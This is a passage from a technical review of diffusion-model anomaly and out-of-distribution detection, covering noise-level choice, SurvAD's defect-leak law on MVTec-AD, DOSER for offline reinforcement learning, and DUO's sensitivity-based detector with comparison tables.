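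On VisA, a set of 10,821 photographs of 12 kinds of product, this rule had an AUROC of 96.0 for whole images, compared with 95.4 for the best of four fixed levels. For individual pixels, the rule raised the AUROC from 96.7 to 97.9. On a measure that gives small and large defects equal weight, a fixed level of 20 was slightly better than the rule (94.3 against 94.1), so the gain seems to come from large defects.

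Part of the gain may come from the noise level itself rather than from better reconstructions. Errors usually grow with the noise level, so giving a suspicious image a higher level tends to raise its score. The feature distance, which is itself an anomaly score, can therefore influence the final result through the choice of noise level. Comparing each error with the errors of familiar images at the same level would remove this effect.

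Tebbe and Tayyub got a larger improvement from another change. They multiply the image's compressed code by a_t, as usual, but add no noise before running the denoiser, which raised the image AUROC from 90.8 to 96.0. Scaling alone destroys no information, since dividing by a_t would restore the code, so noise does not limit the information that reaches the denoiser here. The method may work because the denoiser, which is trained to remove noise at the chosen level, removes part of the defect as if it were noise.

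GLAD, by Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GLAD*, finds the level during the reconstruction itself. In one of their examples, 300 steps are enough to remove a scratch, while restoring a missing component takes 900. Using 900 steps on every image would change normal details, such as the position of a part, and the detector would then mark them as defects. The method works as follows:

1. Add a large amount of noise to the image, for example t = 750, and begin to remove it step by step.
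2. At each level t, take the denoiser's current estimate of the clean image. Because it started from heavy noise, it should look normal.
3. Add noise of level t directly to the original image, and estimate the clean image from that as well. As t falls, this estimate retains more of any defect.
4. Compare the features of the two estimates. When the difference exceeds a threshold, stop and start the final reconstruction from slightly above that level.

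A large defect becomes visible while t is still high, so the final reconstruction starts from a high noise level. A scratch appears later, so its reconstruction starts from a lower level. On MVTec-AD, adding this rule to the basic model raised the image AUROC from 98.3 to 99.0 and the pixel AUROC from 98.0 to 98.5. The higher image AUROC means that the share of pairs of normal and defective images ranked in the wrong order fell from 1.7 to 1.0 per cent.

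The full method, which also trains on artificial defects and keeps the original features in areas that look normal, scored 99.3. Fixed noise levels of t = 350, 550 and 750 scored 98.8, 98.8 and 98.7, so the level made little difference to whole-image detection on this dataset. It mattered more for pixel-level detection, where scores rose from 97.6 at t = 350 to 98.5 at t = 750.

Yao and colleagues still set the starting level and a minimum level for each dataset. They used 750 and 350 for MVTec-AD, and 450 and 200 for VisA. The rule does not save computation either, because the detector has to work down from the starting level to find the right level.

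### Combining a low and a high level

*DiffusionAD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses two fixed noise levels for every image instead of estimating the size of the defect. The low-noise reconstruction keeps fine detail but may also keep a large defect, while the high-noise reconstruction is free of defects but distorted. The denoiser produces each in a single step, and the high-noise reconstruction then guides the low-noise one.

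The paper describes the guidance as a correction to the predicted noise. With its guidance strength of 1, substituting this correction into the formula for the clean image gives a weighted average:

$$\hat{x} = a^2\,\hat{x}_{\text{low}} + s^2\,\hat{x}_{\text{high}}$$

Here a and s are the amounts of signal and noise at the low level, so the weights add up to 1. If a is 0.9, the low-level reconstruction has a weight of 0.81 and the high-level one 0.19. A defect that survives completely in the low-level reconstruction and not at all in the high-level one would keep 81 per cent of its strength.

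The guided reconstruction does not have to be free of defects, because a second network compares it with the input and marks the defective pixels. This network was trained on artificial defects to recognize relevant differences. On VisA, the guidance raised the image AUROC from 98.0 to 98.8 and slowed processing only slightly, from 26.7 to 23.5 images per second. A version that denoised in 400 small steps from one level scored 96.8 and took about 11 seconds per image.

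Zhang and colleagues also varied the noise level without guidance. Detection hardly changed with many small steps, but one-step detection got worse at high noise levels because the reconstructions were poorer. The trained comparison may make the choice of noise level less important, but training it requires artificial defects that are similar enough to real ones.

### Random levels for robot actions

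Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, on a fixed record of past actions, without letting it try new ones. The agent can then overestimate the value of actions missing from the record. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to recognise such actions. Its method, DOSER, trains the model to denoise recorded actions given the state in which the agent took them, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints.

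To check an action, DOSER draws a noise level at random from the distribution used in training. It adds that much noise to the action, removes it in one step and measures the distance between the result and the original. If this reconstruction error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data, DOSER treats the action as unfamiliar. It checks states in the same way with a second diffusion model.

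Wang and colleagues tested the detector on 5,000 recorded actions and on copies with added Gaussian noise. At a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC was 96.4, but a threshold at the 99th percentile caught only 58 per cent of the noisy copies. At a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC was 99.8 and the threshold caught 97 per cent. The threshold wrongly flagged 43 of the unaltered actions, or 0.9 per cent.

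Drawing the noise level at random avoids having to choose one, but whether an action is flagged can then depend on the draw. The standard deviation of the noise can be anything from 0.02 to 80. As with images, the denoiser nearly copies any action at the lower end and receives almost no information about it at the upper end, yet the same threshold applies at every level. Wang and colleagues say that using several random levels makes detection more robust, but they score each action with only one draw.

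A mistaken flag does less harm here than in a hospital, because DOSER does not reject every unfamiliar action. It predicts the state the action would lead to, and penalizes the action if that state is unfamiliar or has a lower estimated value than the state after the best familiar action. Otherwise, it gives the action a bonus. On one simulated running task, the agent scored 63.0 with this method and 58.8 with a penalty for every flagged action. On most of the other eight tasks, the difference was less than 3 points.

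The percentile still has to suit the task. Wang and colleagues used the 99th for most of the simulated running and walking tasks, but the 80th for several with a narrow range of recorded behaviour, and the 60th for one in which a robot hand turns a pen. A threshold at the 60th percentile flags 40 per cent of the training actions. They compared thresholds by measuring how well the trained agent performed in the simulator, which a user with only the recorded actions could not do.

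## Industrial inspection: how much of a defect survives denoising

Detectors that set a noise level for each image, such as GLAD, are designed to add enough noise for denoising to remove the defect. *SurvAD* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much of the defect remains after denoising. The measurements follow a simple formula that also applies to normal details such as wood grain, so settings that remove more of a scratch usually remove more of the grain around it.

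The main test dataset is MVTec-AD, which contains photographs of 15 categories of objects and surfaces. Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues (2021), in *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset*, chose industrial inspection because factories produce few defective items and often do not know in advance which defects will occur. The 3,629 training images therefore show only good products. The test set has 467 images of good products and 1,258 of defective ones, with 73 types of defect. A mask marks the pixels of each defect, so researchers can check whether a detector finds the right place.

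### Starting from the image without adding noise

Most of Zhang's measurements use DeCo-Diff, a diffusion detector that handles all 15 categories with one model. Beizaee, Lodygensky and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Deviations from Normality*, designed it because ordinary diffusion models add noise to the whole image. With little noise, a model tends to keep the defect, but in one of their examples, a model given too much noise turned a wood surface into tile.

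DeCo-Diff works on a compressed version of the image. During training, it adds noise to random patches, and the network learns to correct these while leaving the others unchanged. At test time, it adds no noise. The network starts from the compressed test image and should correct a defect as if it were a noisy patch. Since no noise has obscured the defect, its removal depends entirely on what the network has learned.

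The detector then combines the differences between the input and its reconstruction, in both pixels and the compressed code, into one map called the residual.

### A formula for the leak

DeCo-Diff uses a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise between steps. For an ordinary diffusion model, let σ = s/a be the ratio of noise to signal at a given noise level. Let y be the noisy image divided by a, which restores the original brightness. At step k, the denoiser estimates the clean image as x̂ₖ. The sampler treats the rest of yₖ as noise and shrinks it to the next noise level:

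$$y_{k+1} = \hat{x}_k + \rho_k(y_k-\hat{x}_k) = \rho_k y_k + (1-\rho_k)\hat{x}_k, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{\sigma_{k+1}}{\sigma_k}$$

The mixing ratio ρ is between 0 and 1. DeCo-Diff scales its images differently, but its steps have the same form.

Now treat the test image as a normal image n plus a defect d. To find how much of the defect an image v contains, subtract n and project the difference onto d:

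$$P(v-n) = \frac{\langle v-n,\,d\rangle}{\langle d,\,d\rangle}$$

This is 1 if v contains the whole defect and 0 if it contains none of it. Let Aₖ be the share in yₖ and ℓₖ the share in the estimate x̂ₖ. Applying the projection to both sides of the sampler's formula gives

$$A_{k+1} = \rho_k A_k + (1-\rho_k)\ell_k = \left[\rho_k+(1-\rho_k)r_k\right]A_k, \qquad r_k = \frac{\ell_k}{A_k}$$

The retention rₖ is the share of the remaining defect that the model keeps in its estimate at step k. The leak is the share of the original defect that remains in the final estimate.

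Suppose the sampler takes two steps with a mixing ratio of 0.5, and the retention is 0.3 at both. The first estimate contains 0.3 of the defect, which would be the leak if the sampler stopped there. The next state contains 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 of the defect, because the sampler restores half of what the model removed. The second estimate keeps 0.3 of that, so the leak falls to 0.195. If the retention rises to 0.8 at the second step, the leak is 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52, and the reconstruction is worse than it was after one step, when the leak was 0.3.

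The formula holds for any denoiser, and it implies that extra steps can increase the leak only if the retention rises above its first value.

### Why the leak grows

Measuring the leak exactly requires knowing what each defective product would look like without its defect, so Zhang used 395 synthetic defects pasted into good test images. The table gives the median retention over five steps, from the highest noise level to the lowest. The ideal path is the sequence of states that a perfect denoiser would produce, which can be calculated when the normal image is known.

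| Noise level t | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, on the model's own path | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Defect, on the ideal path | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Normal detail, on the model's own path | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The leak was 0.338 after one step and 0.583 after five. The formula gives only 0.390 after five steps when it uses the retention from the ideal path. The difference between the two five-step values, 0.193, is 79 per cent of the increase from one step to five, and Zhang attributes it to exposure bias.

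Exposure bias is a mismatch between training and use. A diffusion model trains on real images with noise added, but after the first step of denoising it works on its own output. Errors in that output make the next one less accurate. Ning, Sangineto and colleagues (2023) first described the problem for diffusion models in *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*. They added noise to real images and denoised them. The distance between the original and denoised sets of images rose from 0.98 after 100 steps to 3.54 after 1,000. Adding a little extra noise to the training inputs, without training the network to predict it, reduced the 1,000-step distance to 2.74.

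In *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023), Ning, Li and colleagues trace the mismatch to the prediction error at each step. They reduce the mismatch without retraining by scaling down the network's output. *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2025) adds a second cause, the error from taking steps of finite size, and explains that errors in the image and in the network's predictions then reinforce each other.

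These errors lower quality in image generation, but in defect detection it matters whether they preserve the defect. DeCo-Diff's first estimate removes about two thirds of a synthetic defect, but the next state still contains much of it, and the model is then less likely to correct what remains. The 79 per cent figure applies only to this comparison with an ideal path. That path also starts from an image with a pasted defect, which differs from the noisy patches used in training, so exposure bias in a broader sense could account for more.

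### Predicting one setting from another

Zhang found that retention depends on the noise level but hardly at all on how many steps the sampler takes to reach it. Five-step and nine-step paths had retentions within 0.006 of each other at every noise level. Measuring retention in one five-step run is therefore enough for the formula to predict the leak for other step counts, as the table shows.

| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
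|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic defects, predicted leak | 0.338 | 0.429 | 0.539 | 0.587 | 0.603 |
| Synthetic defects, measured leak | 0.338 | 0.411 | 0.535 | 0.583 | 0.605 |
| Real defects, predicted leak | 0.592 | 0.653 | 0.751 | 0.791 | 0.805 |
| Real defects, measured leak | 0.592 | 0.642 | 0.756 | 0.790 | 0.803 |

The 1,220 real defects come from the test set. No photographs exist of the same items without their defects, so Zhang compared each defective item with the most similar good item that the model had not trained on. Some of the difference between two items is normal variation, which the model mostly keeps, so the measured leaks for real defects are probably too high. The predictions still match the measurements.

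The prediction was also accurate for three other diffusion models, to within 0.014 for GLAD, 0.008 for DDAD (which uses a separate model for each product category) and 0.023 for ADM (which was trained only on general photographs). The number of steps made little difference for GLAD, with a leak of 0.203 after one step and 0.227 after 25. Predictions for other samplers, noise schedules and starting levels were within 0.025, except when DeCo-Diff started below t = 7, where the formula overestimated the leak by 0.03 to 0.09.

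With very small steps, the recursion becomes what Zhang calls the survival law. In one small step, the defect shrinks by the fraction (1 − r) times the relative fall in σ. If the retention stays constant, adding up these steps gives

$$A_{\text{end}} = A_{\text{start}}\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{end}}}{\sigma_{\text{start}}}\right)^{1-r}$$

If σ falls to a hundredth of its starting value, a retention of 0.5 leaves 10 per cent of the defect, while a retention of 0.95 leaves 79 per cent. When the retention varies, the full law uses its average over log σ. The late steps remove little because retention is high by then. DeCo-Diff's last interval covers 31 per cent of the total fall in log σ, as much as its first, but has a retention of 0.95. A sampler with fewer steps leaves less of the defect because each step applies the retention at its starting noise level, which is lower than at later levels,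 over a longer interval.

### Normal details follow the same law

The derivation also holds when d is a normal detail, such as the grain of a wooden board or the weave of a carpet. A good reconstruction should keep these details, because any that it loses appear in the residual as false alarms. The table of retentions shows that DeCo-Diff keeps more of a normal detail than of a defect at every noise level, but not all of it.

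Suppose a scratch and the grain beside it both have a contrast of 10. With one denoising step, DeCo-Diff keeps 34 per cent of the scratch and 84 per cent of the grain, which leaves residuals of 6.6 and 1.6. With five steps, it keeps 58 per cent of the scratch. If it also keeps 90 per cent of the grain, the residuals are 4.2 and 1.0. One step removes more of the scratch, but in both cases the scratch's residual is about four times the grain's.

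Zhang compares settings using pixel average precision, the share of correct detections averaged down the ranking. Senellart and colleagues applied the same measure to voxels. The figures here are means over the product categories.

*DRÆM* (Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj, 2021) recommends average precision because defects cover so few pixels. Suppose 10,000 pixels out of a million are defective, and 20,000 normal pixels score higher than all of them. The AUROC is still 98%, because the other 970,000 normal pixels score lower than the defective ones. Average precision is only about 19%, because at least two thirds of the pixels flagged at any threshold are normal.

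The table compares changes to DeCo-Diff on MVTec-AD. The first four rows concern the denoising path, and the last three concern training.

| Version of DeCo-Diff | Pixel average precision |
|---|---|
| Five steps, no changes | 76.8 |
| Best number of steps for each category, chosen with the true masks | 77.4 |
| Defective area regenerated from heavy noise, using the true mask | 78.6 |
| The same, using the detector's own estimate of the mask | 72.7 at best |
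| Extra training on pasted defects along the ideal path | 78.6 |
| Extra training on the model's own states | 77.8 |
| The same, only on the defective parts | 77.1 |

Zhang tried six changes to the path and four to the training, and none scored above 78.7. Even with the true masks, choosing the number of steps for each category could add only 0.6 points. The averages hide large gains and losses in individual categories. Using one step instead of five lowered the score by 21.8 points for carpet and 22.0 for leather, which have fine textures, but raised it by 3.1 for metal grids. Regenerating the defective area raised the score by 20.1 points for transistors but lowered it by 9.7 for bottles.

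An earlier experiment by Beizaee and colleagues fits this account. They passed each clean estimate directly to the next step instead of mixing it with the previous state, which amounts to setting ρ to 0. In the two-step example with retentions of 0.3 and 0.8, this would cut the leak from 0.52 to 0.24. Pixel average precision rose from 72.9 with one step to 75.1 with two, but fell to 73.6 with ten. With the usual mixing, it stayed at about 75 from two steps to ten. The direct method removes more of a defect at every step, but it should also remove more normal detail.

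The limit of 78.7 is an experimental result and does not follow from the law. The law allows defects and details to have different retentions, and a better denoiser could widen the gap between them. The extra training on pasted defects widened it somewhat, lowering the leak from 0.583 to 0.454 with almost no change in the error on normal areas. Zhang argues that this improvement is limited, because a small patch of a defect in a random texture may look exactly like normal variation.

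### Learning to compare the input and the reconstruction

If further changes to the reconstruction would help little, a detector can still change how it compares the reconstruction with the input. A detector that uses a simple residual has to average it over neighbouring pixels to smooth out errors on normal detail, which also blurs the edges of defects. DeCo-Diff flagged 48 per cent of the normal pixels within eight pixels of a real defect, at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of those farther away.

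In their detector, DRÆM, Zavrtanik and colleagues replaced the fixed comparison between input and reconstruction with a trained network, as DiffusionAD later did. They trained this network on defect-free images with pieces of unrelated textures pasted in at random shapes and opacities. The pieces do not need to look like real defects, because the network learns which differences matter. DRÆM improved pixel average precision by 13.4 points over the best earlier detector they compared it with. It still had trouble detecting missing parts, such as the cut leads of a transistor, where only ordinary background is visible.

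*CostFilter-AD* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares features from each position in the input with features from every position in one or more reconstructions. A network filters these comparisons into a new anomaly map, and the method takes a weighted average of this map and the original detector's. On MVTec-AD the new map has a weight of only 0.05. With DeCo-Diff as the original detector, the plain residual scored 76.8, the filtered map alone scored 73.9, and the weighted average scored 80.5.

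*SurvAD* offers an explanation. A defect that the model has partly removed leaves a small residual, much like the error on a normal detail. A network that can lower scores may learn to erase both. SurvAD therefore uses a comparator that can add evidence of a defect but can barely reduce the score from the residual. For a pixel with residual m, between 0 and 1, the new score is

$$o = w\log\frac{m}{1-m} + b + \log(1+e^{h}) - \log 2$$

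Here w and b are learned constants, and w stays above 1. The network calculates h from the input, the reconstruction and the residual. The term log(1 + eʰ) is always positive, so the network can raise a score without limit but can lower it by at most log 2, or about 0.69. If it finds no evidence anywhere, every pixel's score falls by the same 0.69, so their order doesn't change.

For example, take two pixels with residuals of 0.2 and 0.1, and set w to 1 and b to 0. Without evidence, their scores are −2.08 and −2.89. If h is 2 for the second pixel, its score rises to −0.76, above the first pixel's. The network can lower the first pixel's rank only by raising other pixels above it.

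In an ablation with one random seed, the comparator scored 79.4. Removing the lower limit lowered the score to 75.2, which is worse than using no comparator. A network that did not build on the residual's score scored 69.4.

Zhang also trained the comparator on good images that DeCo-Diff had not seen. A high percentile of the residual averaged 8.4 on DeCo-Diff's training images, 22.3 on held-out good images and 24.4 on good test images. A comparator trained only on DeCo-Diff's training images would learn from unrealistically accurate reconstructions of normal details. Thresholds are chosen on a separate calibration set for the same reason. The benefit here was small, averaging 0.4 points over three seeds, and could be due to chance.

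### What the comparator improves

The complete SurvAD detector combines the comparator with the extra training on pasted defects. The table gives its pixel average precision, averaged over three runs.

| Detector | MVTec-AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| DeCo-Diff | 76.8 | 57.5 |
| With extra training only | 78.6 | 57.3 |
| With comparator only | 79.2 | 60.2 |
| With both | 80.7 | 60.0 |

SurvAD's comparator adds less than 2 per cent to the processing time. On MVTec-AD the full detector performs about as well as DeCo-Diff with CostFilter-AD, but its comparator has only 4.9 million trainable parameters, compared with 43.6 million. Averaging CostFilter-AD's map with SurvAD's raised the score further, to 81.3, so the two maps do not contain exactly the same information.

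Most of the comparator's gain comes from outlining defects more precisely. When Zhang excluded normal pixels within eight pixels of a defect, the gain on MVTec-AD shrank from 2.6 points to 0.5. The comparator did find some defective pixels that the model had reconstructed too well, raising the share of these caught from 75.1 to 77.4 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. SurvAD was no better than DeCo-Diff at deciding whether a whole product is defective, with an AUROC of 99.2 on MVTec-AD and 96.1 on VisA.

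Some failures come from other parts of the detector. The supplement to *Correcting Deviations from Normality* (2025) shows faint scratches that disappear when DeCo-Diff compresses the image, and large displaced parts that the model does not detect as abnormal. It also shows "footprints of the anomaly" that remain after reconstruction, which are examples of the leak.

### Where the law applies

The leak is defined only when an unfamiliar input has a normal version to subtract, as a scratched board does and a photo of a house number given to a model trained on animals and vehicles does not. The law therefore describes how local defects survive, and the experiments test it only on industrial inspection. The evidence linking the leak to pixel average precision comes mainly from one model, DeCo-Diff.

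The law also assumes the simplest kind of deterministic sampler. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the recursion still holds with a smaller mixing ratio and an extra random term that averages to zero, so individual reconstructions can differ from the prediction. *InvAD* runs the diffusion process towards noise and checks whether the result looks like the noise that normal images produce. Because it doesn't reconstruct the image, it avoids repeated denoising and the need to fine-tune the noise strength.

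A user who has only good products cannot calculate the retention from the law and has to measure it on pasted defects. The user can then predict the leak for other step counts from one run, but how well the predictions apply to real defects depends on how realistic the pasted ones are. SurvAD's extra training and its comparator also depend on synthetic defects. The comparator does not help every detector, and it lowered pixel average precision on VisA by 1.8 points when used with Dinomaly, which reconstructs the features of a pretrained network instead of pixels.

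## Natural images: when unfamiliar inputs are easier to denoise

Unlike a scratched product, a photo of a house number has no normal version to restore, so its reconstruction error depends on how well a model trained on other photos can denoise it. Javid and colleagues show that even a perfect denoiser can have a lower error on unfamiliar photos than on familiar ones. Their detector, DUO, combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the network is to small changes in its input.

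### What a perfect denoiser returns

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image x_t. The denoiser with the smallest average squared error returns the average of these clean images, weighted by how probable each one is given x_t. We write D_p(x_t) for this average when the clean images come from the familiar data p. Training minimizes squared error on familiar data, so a real denoiser gets closer to D_p as it improves.

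Even D_p makes errors, because noise destroys information. Its average squared error on familiar inputs, V_p, measures how hard the familiar data are to denoise. The unfamiliar data q have a best denoiser of their own, D_q, with an average error of V_q. A user cannot train D_q without unfamiliar examples, but it helps to explain the errors of D_p. The average error of D_p on unfamiliar inputs, minus its average error on familiar ones, is

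$$\text{gap}(t) = (V_q - V_p) + \mathbb{E}_q\left\| D_q(x_t) - D_p(x_t) \right\|^2$$

where the last term is an average over noisy unfamiliar inputs. To derive this, split the error on an unfamiliar input x into two parts:

$$x - D_p(x_t) = \bigl(x - D_q(x_t)\bigr) + \bigl(D_q(x_t) - D_p(x_t)\bigr)$$

Squaring gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because D_q(x_t) is the average of the unfamiliar inputs that fit x_t. The square of the first part averages to V_q, and subtracting V_p gives the formula.

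The last term of the gap is the mismatch, the extra error from using the wrong denoiser. Reconstruction detectors rely on this term, which is never negative. The difference in difficulty, V_q − V_p, can have either sign. If the unfamiliar inputs are easier to denoise by more than the mismatch, their average error is lower, and the detector tends to rank them as more familiar than the familiar inputs. Images of house numbers are smooth, so they have little fine detail for a denoiser to get wrong, whereas no denoiser can recover every hair of a cat from a noisy photo. This would explain why diffusion models share the complexity bias of autoencoders.

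The problem comes from using the size of the error as the score. A larger network or longer training cannot correct it, because both only bring the network closer to D_p.

### Two points and two sheets

The effect already appears with single numbers instead of images. Suppose familiar inputs are always −1 or +1, equally often, and an unfamiliar input is 0. The best denoiser for the familiar inputs weighs the two possible answers and returns

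$$D_p(x_t) = \tanh\left(\frac{a_t x_t}{s_t^2}\right)$$

which is always between −1 and 1. With heavy noise, a_t = 0.3, a noisy value of 0.5 fits both answers almost equally well, so the estimate is only 0.16. With light noise, a_t = 0.95, the same noisy value gives an estimate of almost exactly 1. The table gives the average squared errors and the two terms of the gap.

| | Heavy noise, a_t = 0.3 | Light noise, a_t = 0.95 |
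|---|---|---|
| Error on the familiar points | 0.91 | 0.004 |
| Error on the unfamiliar point | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Difference in difficulty | −0.91 | −0.004 |
| Mismatch | 0.08 | 0.75 |

With heavy noise, the denoiser usually returns a value near 0, which is the unfamiliar point. With light noise, it moves the unfamiliar point most of the way to −1 or +1 and restores the familiar points almost perfectly. The errors for familiar and unfamiliar points are equal when a_t is about 0.73.

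A reconstruction through many small steps would return −1 or +1 instead of a blurred average, but this would not help with heavy noise. The squared error would always be 1 on the unfamiliar point. On a familiar point, it would be 0 when the sampler returns the right value and 4 when it returns the wrong one. At a_t = 0.3, the error on a familiar point would average at least 1.5.

Javid and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the familiar data lie on two parallel flat sheets and the unfamiliar data lie halfway between them. Both have the same spread along the sheets, so errors in those directions cancel on average and only the direction across the sheets matters. Which group has the larger error depends on

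$$\zeta_t = \frac{\omega\,a_t}{s_t}$$

where ω is the distance between the sheets. This is the separation that remains after the image shrinks, relative to the noise. Unfamiliar inputs have the lower average error when ζ is small and the higher one when it is large. In the example with two points, ω is 2, so ζ is 0.63 with heavy noise and 6.1 with light noise.

Reconstruction error can fail even at fairly low noise levels. DUO's reconstruction error uses five noise levels from t = 10 to t = 150, and on its own it has an AUROC of 14.8 for a model trained on CIFAR10 and tested on house numbers. To find out why, Javid and colleagues used a second denoiser, trained on house numbers, in place of D_q. The house numbers were easier to denoise, and the mismatch offset only 18 to 51 per cent of this advantage. A model trained on CIFAR-100 gave the same result. The sum of the two estimated terms was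 within 8.3 per cent of the measured gap, so the formula describes real networks well, even though they are not perfect denoisers.

### Sensitivity as a second signal

The denoiser outputs an estimate of the clean value but not its uncertainty, which can be measured by the variance of the clean value given the noisy one. In the example with two points, this variance is close to 1 when the estimate is near 0, because −1 and +1 are about equally likely. It is close to 0 when the estimate is near 1, because the clean value is almost certainly +1. The unfamiliar point has a higher average variance than the familiar ones, at 0.25 versus 0.004 with light noise and 0.92 versus 0.91 with heavy noise.

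A user can measure this variance without knowing the clean value, because an identity that Miyasawa published in 1961 relates it to the slope of the denoiser:

$$\text{variance of } x \text{ given } x_t = \frac{s_t^2}{a_t}\cdot\frac{dD_p}{dx_t}$$

If a small change in the noisy input causes a large change in the estimate, the denoiser is close to switching from one answer to another. For images, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, and the slope becomes the Jacobian, the matrix of how each output pixel changes with each input pixel. In the two-sheet model, the total variance is higher on average for unfamiliar inputs at every noise level between no noise and pure noise.

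This result depends on how the familiar data are distributed. If they form a single Gaussian cluster, the best denoiser is linear, so its sensitivity is the same for every input and does not help distinguish them.

DUO measures the response of an inner layer instead of the output:

1. Add noise to the image at a chosen level.
2. Pick 32 random directions. Along each one, move the noisy image slightly forwards and slightly backwards, and run the network on both versions.
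3. At the chosen layer, subtract one version's features from the other's and divide by the distance between the two inputs.
4. Find the three patterns that account for most of these changes, and add up their strengths (the three largest eigenvalues).

This takes 64 network evaluations per noise level. DUO does this at three levels and uses five more evaluations for the reconstruction error, for a total of 197.

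Javid and colleagues choose an inner layer because later layers can weaken or cancel the response. They show that in the two-sheet model, a denoiser with nearly the lowest possible error can be more sensitive for unfamiliar inputs at an inner layer but less sensitive for them at the output. Tests on trained networks agree with this. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, sensitivity rose at the inner layers but hardly changed or fell at the output. DUO also did better using only the three strongest patterns, with an average AUROC of 89.7, compared with 86.2 when all 32 were added up.

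### Setting the detector from familiar images

DUO uses 500 held-out familiar images to choose a layer, a set of noise levels and a weight for each signal. To choose the layer, it makes copies of these images, rotating them by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and flipping them vertically. It then picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the copies from the originals. The best layer had an AUROC of 87 for CIFAR10 and 69 for house numbers.

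DUO keeps three of the five noise levels used for the reconstruction error. It picks the three at which sensitivity varies least, relative to its average, across unaltered familiar images. This favours steady measurements but does not test whether those levels help detect unfamiliar images.

After converting both signals to Z-scores, z_R for reconstruction and z_J for sensitivity, DUO combines them:

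$$S = \gamma z_R + (1-\gamma) z_J, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\Delta_R - \rho\,\Delta_J}{(1-\rho)(\Delta_R+\Delta_J)}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two signals on familiar images, and Δ_R and Δ_J are the average increases in reconstruction error and sensitivity on the altered copies, in standard deviations. For CIFAR10, rotating and flipping raised sensitivity by 2.63 but reconstruction error by only 0.44. The correlation was −0.10, so the formula gives reconstruction error a weight of 0.21. For faces, both signals rose by about 2, and the weight was 0.51.

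The rotated copies are proxy anomalies, like the bright lines that Kunte and colleagues drew on spectrograms. They test whether a layer responds to a wrongly arranged image, which suits photographs taken upright. A satellite image has no natural top, so a rotated copy is as familiar as the original and would help little in choosing a layer. For a test on records of simulated robots, Javid and colleagues replaced the rotations with noisy, shuffled and time-reversed sequences of movements. The detector then recognized random movements almost perfectly.

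To see how much performance these rules lose, they also chose the layer and noise levels using one set of unfamiliar images, mostly faces. The average AUROC rose from 89.7 to 92.0. For the model trained on CIFAR-100, the score on faces rose from 54.4 to 76.9, while the scores on CIFAR-10 and house numbers fell slightly. The rules therefore lose some performance compared with tuning on unfamiliar examples, though tuning on the wrong examples may help little.

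### Other ways to read a denoiser

Four other recent detectors also avoid relying on the size of the reconstruction error. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly measures the uncertainty of the denoiser's output. For each noisy image, it adds up the variance along the three directions in which the clean image is most uncertain. Finding these directions takes repeated rounds of small changes to the input, totaling 7,000 evaluations per image.

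Shoushtari and colleagues argue that a denoiser trained on familiar data should also have a larger average error on unfamiliar inputs. But their inequality compares D_p with D_q on the same unfamiliar inputs, so it only shows that the mismatch is not negative and leaves out the difference in difficulty between the two datasets. This difference matters in their own experiment, where reconstruction error had an average AUROC of 65.2 over 12 pairs of datasets, while their score reached 83.4 at the same noise levels.

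*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the network's outputs for an image and a transformed copy of it are consistent. The method rotates, flips or slightly shifts the noisy image, runs the network, undoes the transformation on the output and compares the result with the output for the untransformed image. The two should nearly match for familiar images if the familiar data look much the same after these transformations. For other images, nothing in training makes the outputs match. A map of the differences can show which parts of an image are inconsistent. In radar images of the sea, the differences were concentrated on ships and their wakes, even though the model had been trained on ordinary photographs. The method is less suited to data with a strong orientation.

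DiffPath, a detector by Heng and colleagues, uses the size of the predicted noise and how fast the prediction changes between noise levels. SCOPED, by Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, relates the size of the network's estimate to its curvature, a measure of how the estimate changes with the input. Both use one diffusion model for all datasets, so a new kind of familiar data requires recalibrating the detector but not training a new model.

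### Twelve pairs of datasets

Javid and colleagues compared DUO with these detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN) and faces (CelebA), using each in turn as the familiar dataset and the other three as unfamiliar. Each test had 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images. The first two columns of scores show DUO's signals on their own. The last column shows scores for the 2022 detector by Graham and colleagues, which combines reconstructions from many noise levels.

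| Familiar / unfamiliar | Reconstruction only | Sensitivity only | DUO | EigenScore | Many noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA / CIFAR10 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 100 | 96.5 | 92.2 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-100 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 100 | 94.4 | 92.8 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 55.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 88.8 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR10 / CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 86.1 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR10 / SVHN | 14.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.4 |
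| CIFAR10 / CelebA | 82.7 | 80.0 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR10 | 52.4 | 63.3 | 65.7 | 64.2 | 46.2 |
| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 69.7 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 42.7 | 49.6 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 12.2 | 89.9 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 87.0 |
| SVHN / CIFAR10 | 99.3 | 86.1 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 96.3 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 99.4 | 86.6 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 97.2 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 100 | 90.0 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
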